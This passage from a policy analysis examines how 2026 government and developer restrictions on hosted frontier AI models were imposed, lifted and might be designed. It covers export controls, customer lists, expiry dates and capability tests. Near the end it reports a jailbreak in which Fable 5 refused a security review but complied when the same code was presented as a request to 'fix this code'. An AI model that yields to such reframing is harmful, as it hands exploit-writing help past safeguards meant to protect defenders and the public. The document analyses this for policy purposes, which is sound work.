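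It is too early to say whether the rule works. BIS is relying partly on threats to get other countries to cooperate, including import restrictions and tighter chip controls for those that tolerate evasion. BIS's own role is also unclear, which matters because its expertise in licensing isn't much use if others draft the rules. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote this one, according to BIS (2026). *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never before seen a BIS rule that BIS hadn't written.

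### What a hosted model has in common with these cases

Export control has probably worked best on the machines that print the most advanced chips. One Dutch company, ASML, makes them. Each is the size of a bus and needs regular servicing, and the Dutch government has not allowed any to go to China. Encryption was at the other extreme, and a hosted model falls somewhere between them:

| What helps | Encryption | Hacking tools | Advanced AI chips | Hosted frontier model |
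|---|---|---|---|---|
| A scarce physical item | No | No | Yes | Only the chips it runs on |
| Few suppliers | No | No | Yes | Yes, for some months |
| Allied cooperation | Uneven | Yes, on paper | Mixed | Very little |
| Clear criteria | From 1998 | From 2022 | In the published rules | From developers, but not from the White House |
| Checks after delivery | Hardly any | Hardly any | Possible but difficult | Good, if the developer keeps records |

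A hosted model is easier to monitor than an exported chip. A chip exporter has to trust the buyer or send someone to check, and CNAS has estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. A developer that hosts its model can see what a partner is doing with it the same day. Officials can't see this directly, so they depend on the developer, which earns money from the customers it is supposed to monitor.

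Having few suppliers makes AI models easier to control, but only briefly. ASML has had no rival in its best machines for years, whereas in less than five months an open-weight model came close to Mythos Preview at writing exploits. A six-month wait for a license would not be unusual for a chip factory, but a model license that took that long could arrive after the control had lost its purpose. Recipient licensing for models would therefore have to be quick, and would need something like the Diffusion Rule's test for dropping a control once a better open model exists.

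Clear criteria are the easiest to supply. BIS has already published criteria for hacking tools, which it wrote after security researchers explained the flaws in its first attempt. Officials could adapt these for a cyber-capable model without revealing the NSA's classified tests.

Allied cooperation would take much longer. Wassenaar works by consensus and Russia is a member, so it is unlikely to produce a new agreement on AI models. The United States would have to build a smaller group with countries such as Britain, Japan and the Netherlands, though in June it treated their citizens the same as Russians. Without such a group, a developer in another country could sell the same capability to customers the United States had refused.

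## How reversible are restrictions and releases?

Supporters of distribution lists say that starting with a few organizations keeps a developer's options open, because it can add customers later but can't undo a release to everyone. Critics worry that a temporary list will become permanent. Whether they are right depends on what is being reversed, since cutting off access to a model, lifting a restriction and recalling what has already spread differ greatly in difficulty.

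### Cutting off, lifting and recalling

A provider can cut off a hosted model within hours, since it only has to stop answering requests. Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*, a commentary by Legion LegalTech's law firm, Spencer Fane. Both models became unavailable to everyone the same day.

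Lifting a restriction takes little technical work. Fable 5 came back the day after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick dropped the license requirement, although customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait longer. Getting an official to decide is harder, because one who lifts a restriction too early may be blamed for an attack. During a long delay, a hospital may miss a flaw that the model would have found, but nobody is likely to trace that back to the delay.

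Developers usually cannot recall a model once copies have spread. Z.ai ended its own two-week access list for GLM-5.3 by putting the weights online. If it deleted the files, everyone who had downloaded them would still have a working copy.

A developer can't recall a hosted model's answers either. Closing a customer's account doesn't delete an exploit the customer has saved. US agencies accuse Moonshot of using Fable 5's answers to train Kimi K3, and switching off Fable 5 wouldn't remove anything Kimi K3 had learned from them. An attacker who learned of a flaw from the model will still know about it, although a patch can make that knowledge useless.

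So the supporters' argument is very strong for weights and weaker for a hosted model. A developer that regrets selling a hosted model to everyone can stop future answers but can't take back past ones. A distribution list limits how many dangerous answers get out while the developer is still learning what the model can do, and so do classifiers, as long as they work. That limit hardly matters for the few simple bugs in the Amazon report, but even three days of open access to a model that can write exploits against a power grid could do lasting damage.

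### How the 2026 restrictions ended

| Restriction | Duration | What ended it | Who could end it | Published condition or deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, until the public got a model of the same class | 63 days | New safety classifiers | Anthropic | Better safeguards, with no measure or date |
| Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 18 days | A new classifier, talks and commitments | The commerce secretary | None |
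| GPT-5.6 preview | 11 days to reported approval, 13 to public release | Government tests and meetings | OpenAI formally, officials in practice | None from the government |

Of the three decision-makers, only Anthropic published any condition in advance, but it didn't say in April how reliable its safeguards had to be. On June 9 it judged them good enough, and three days later the government acted as if they weren't. With a published test, both sides would at least have been judging the safeguards against the same number.

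Lutnick's order applied "until further notice", according to the Bloomberg story in News Times. In a June 26 letter, he wrote that talks with Anthropic had "yielded significant progress", Axios reported, but he didn't mention any change for Fable 5, according to Fortune (2026). The public therefore knew that Anthropic was closer to getting its main product back, but not what the company still had to do.

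The GPT-5.6 preview had a clearer purpose. Officials wanted US intelligence agencies to identify threats before criminals and hostile governments could use the model, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 gets staggered release*. Such a restriction would naturally end when the agencies finished looking, but nobody said how long that would take. OpenAI promised general availability only "in the coming weeks". In Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), a White House official then insisted that the decision had been OpenAI's all along. A company that wants a restriction lifted doesn't know whom to ask if nobody admits to having the power to lift it.

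All three restrictions were short by the standards of export control, where officials did not lift restrictions on most encryption until 2000. But these cases were the most likely to end quickly, because each involved a famous company with a valuable product to sell, and the companies in the two government cases could send their experts to Washington. A small developer might wait much longer for a restriction to be lifted.

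Eighteen days is also a long time for a model that will soon be replaced. Fable 5 had a successor by September, so the shutdown took up at least 15% of its time as Anthropic's best public model.

### What the shutdown cost customers

The most detailed complaint came from Legion LegalTech, whose software drafts pleadings, discovery requests and motions for lawyers. It told the court that Fable 5 was "integral" to its platform, according to MLex. It has Canadian developers, so part of its team would have lost access even if Anthropic had managed to cut off only foreigners.

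Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). It argued that a company can't regain the competitive ground it loses during a suspension because AI moves so fast. It added that each further day sidelined its engineers and eroded its ability to survive, according to Business Today's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 ban sparks lawsuit against US Commerce Department* (2026).

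Legion's claim of "existential" harm is hard to believe without more evidence. Legion had an incentive to exaggerate, because a plaintiff generally has to show irreparable harm to get the injunction it was asking for. News reports on the complaint give no figure for its losses. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, which isn't long to become dependent on it, and Anthropic's older models kept running. Legion may still have built its plans around the new model.

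Accounts also differ on what Legion lost. TechSpot reported that Anthropic had already restored Fable 5 with nationality checks when Legion sued, but Anthropic says it kept the model off for everyone until July 1.

Forrester's *Total Recall* judged that the suspension was unlikely to have a substantial impact on large companies, because most hadn't yet built the model into their products. Gartner's *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell* also described the immediate impact as limited. Both firms sell advice on this kind of risk, so they had little reason to play it down. Forrester warned that the next suspension might come later in a model's life, when companies depend on it more.

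The shutdown did interrupt some work that officials presumably wanted to continue. The UK's AI Security Institute lost access while evaluating the models, The Next Web reported. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access to Fable 5, though he didn't claim that any patient had been harmed (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*).

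Trusted partners probably had a harder time finding a substitute than ordinary customers. A company that used Fable 5 to summarize contracts could switch to Opus 4.8 and get slightly worse summaries. A security team that used Mythos 5 to confirm flaws needed a model with relaxed safeguards, because the safeguards on public models block much of that work. Being on a list can therefore make an organization more dependent on one model.

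The restrictions also harmed Anthropic, though it hasn't said how much. Its IPO prospectus warns investors that the government could impose similar restrictions again and that such actions could cause "significant reputational harm" whatever their outcome, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

### How buyers and governments responded

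Forrester told companies not to rush to a foreign supplier. A European or Chinese model is subject to its own government's export controls, so switching replaces one dependency with another. Forrester recommended building software that can send work to several models, testing substitutes in advance, and listing every product that depends on a particular model, including products bought from other vendors.

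Gartner advised companies to choose a fallback for each task in case a model becomes unavailable, instead of accepting whichever model Anthropic switches them to. For some work the fallback is a person. Gartner also recommended pausing any task where worse answers would be unacceptable, and checking contracts, since most don't cover suspensions ordered by a government.

Testing three substitute models is good advice for a large bank. A small utility probably has nobody to do this, so a restriction that officials can impose in an evening would harm it more.

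Politicians and officials abroad reacted more strongly. *Dependence Day?* (2026), a note from the French AI and Digital Council, an advisory body, described the shutdown as a step toward normalizing cutoffs of foreign services and called for enough European computing power to develop alternatives. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing power with countries such as Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain.

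These plans will take years if they happen at all. Days before the shutdown, the EU had announced a technology package that aims for about €422 billion of investment over ten years, but Nolan reports that the European Commission hadn't confirmed how to finance it. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, said in Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) that Chinese open models would be an attractive backup for some uses. He also said that no other country is close enough to the United States in chips and data centers to worry the administration much.

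Even so, lost trust may be harder to reverse than the shutdown itself. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*, compares the shutdown with Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks about American surveillance. Kerry was acting commerce secretary when the story broke. President Obama reassured Americans that one of the programs didn't apply to US citizens, which alarmed foreigners. The government later declassified many documents and added safeguards for them, but the distrust lasted, and Europe's highest court has since struck down two agreements on sending personal data to the United States.

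The comparison is imperfect, because Snowden revealed years of secret surveillance while the export controls lasted only 18 days. But in both cases, officials treated close allies and other foreigners worse than Americans. Restoring the allies' access doesn't prove that they won't lose it again.

No second order of this kind is known so far. David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst, predicted in Fortune (2026) that Anthropic and the government would reconcile within 48 hours and that the same thing would happen again in six weeks. Both predictions were wrong, as far as anyone outside the government can tell. He also predicted a chilling effect on other developers, which is more consistent with OpenAI's decision ten days later to accept a limited preview.

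### Do the restrictions persist?

The end of the export controls didn't fully restore Anthropic's position before June 12. Its promise to give the government early access to new models has no end date. According to DW, Lutnick tied the lifting of the controls to commitments covering Mythos, Fable and future models, and said he could reimpose restrictions if Anthropic broke them or if circumstances changed. Because "circumstances" could mean almost anything, Anthropic can't fully control whether the restrictions return.

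But most of these commitments concern testing and sharing information. They may delay a launch, but they don't limit who can use the model afterward. A government could reasonably keep testing powerful models long after it stopped restricting any of them, so the survival of these commitments is weak evidence that restrictions on customers persist.

The list for Mythos-class models is better evidence. About eight months after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic still limits Mythos 5.2 to vetted organizations, but access has become much wider. Anthropic added its scanning option in August, and by November security teams could apply for Mythos-class models instead of waiting for an invitation. By contrast, OpenAI's list for GPT-5.6 ended after 13 days.

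In August, Anthropic said its goal had always been to expand this kind of defense "to as many defenders as we safely can". That goal includes no test for when the list should end.

The list has lasted partly because Anthropic keeps putting new models on it. Mythos Preview was followed by Mythos 5, then 5.1, then 5.2. By the time GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at writing exploits, Anthropic's partners already had a better model. Their head start on any particular capability was temporary, but a list reserved for the company's strongest cyber model could continue indefinitely, because the company will always have one.

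A better test of persistence is whether a developer gives the public the older capability once it is available elsewhere. By this test, Anthropic's restriction has mostly persisted. Anybody with the hardware can use GLM-5.3 to write exploits that were exceptional in April, but Anthropic's public models still block most such work. Under its July policy on exploit writing, Anthropic keeps these blocks even if a rival releases a model that can do the work.

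Anthropic may be right to keep its list. A hosted model is far more convenient for a criminal than an open one that needs rented servers, and Anthropic's current models are better at this work than GLM-5.3. But the reason for the list has changed since April, when the company justified it as a way to give defenders time. It now looks more like a permanent identity check for dangerous work. Such a check is easier to justify when anyone qualified can pass it, and Anthropic has moved toward that by opening applications.

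### Rules that force a decision

An expiry date is the simplest protection against a restriction that nobody gets around to lifting, because officials who want to keep the restriction have to renew it. The FRONTIER Act would allow emergency orders to last 45 days at first, followed by renewable periods of 90 days.

Suppose the government had imposed the Mythos Preview list on April 7 and followed the same timetable. The order would have come up for renewal on May 22. Maintainers had by then patched only a small share of the serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, so officials would have had a good reason to renew it. The next deadline would have been August 20, six days after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but before it published the weights. A second renewal would have extended the order to November 18, 82 days after a model with similar skills became available for anyone to download.

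Expiry dates are also weaker than they look if the same official can renew them indefinitely. Under American law, a national emergency ends after a year unless the president continues it. Jimmy Carter declared one over Iran in 1979, and presidents have kept renewing it for more than four decades. Each renewal of a restriction on an AI model should therefore require fresh evidence, and after the first or second renewal, someone other than the official who imposed the restriction should decide.

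Whether a lapsed restriction can be restored also depends on what it covered. If an order keeping a hosted model from the public expires by accident, officials can issue another the next day. If an order against publishing weights expires because of a missed deadline, the developer could publish them, and a new order could not recall them. Automatic expiry therefore suits hosted models much better. For weights, a scheduled review that requires a decision would be safer.

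A scheduled review could work for private lists too. Every 90 days, Anthropic could publish how many partners it has, how many flaws they have fixed, what rival models can do, and why the list should continue. It has already published some of these numbers for open-source software. In June, Anthropic asked for "a durable, transparent process" that would give cyber defenders certainty about access, and it could offer some of that certainty without waiting for a law.

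A capability test would tie the end of a restriction to rival models' progress instead of a fixed date. Government testers would measure the restricted model and its rivals on the same tasks. Once a freely downloadable model scored within an agreed margin of the restricted one, the restriction would end unless officials gave written reasons to keep it. GLM-5.3's reported score on ExploitBench was within three points of Mythos Preview's, so a five-point margin would have forced a decision in late August. The testers would have to run both models themselves to make the scores comparable.

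Once an open model with similar capabilities is available, a restriction protects much less than it did, and keeping it still hinders defenders. The main objection to lifting it at that point is that the least careful developer in the world would set everyone's rules, since Z.ai could end an American restriction by releasing an open model. Officials could still keep the restriction if they gave written reasons, for example that the open model is too expensive for most criminals to run. Anthropic's proposed scale for jailbreaks already relies on the same principle.

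Notice before a cutoff addresses the opposite problem, restrictions that take effect too quickly. With a week's warning, Legion could have moved its work to another model and a trusted partner could have finished checking its patches. But a week would also give attackers time to exploit the flaw that worried officials and save the results, so no government should wait that long when a jailbreak is severe.

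A narrower cutoff would often avoid this dilemma. According to Forrester, the June bypass involved asking Fable 5 to "fix this code" after it had refused to review the same code for security problems. Anthropic could have sent requests about code to an older model while it trained the new classifier. Programmers would have complained, but people using Fable 5 for other work, such as drafting legal motions, could have continued.

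Developers could also include notice periods in their contracts with trusted partners. Anthropic could keep its right to withdraw access immediately for suspected misuse, but promise 30 days' warning before removing a partner for other reasons. A government order like the one in June would override that promise, but most partners are more likely to lose access because a developer has revised its criteria.
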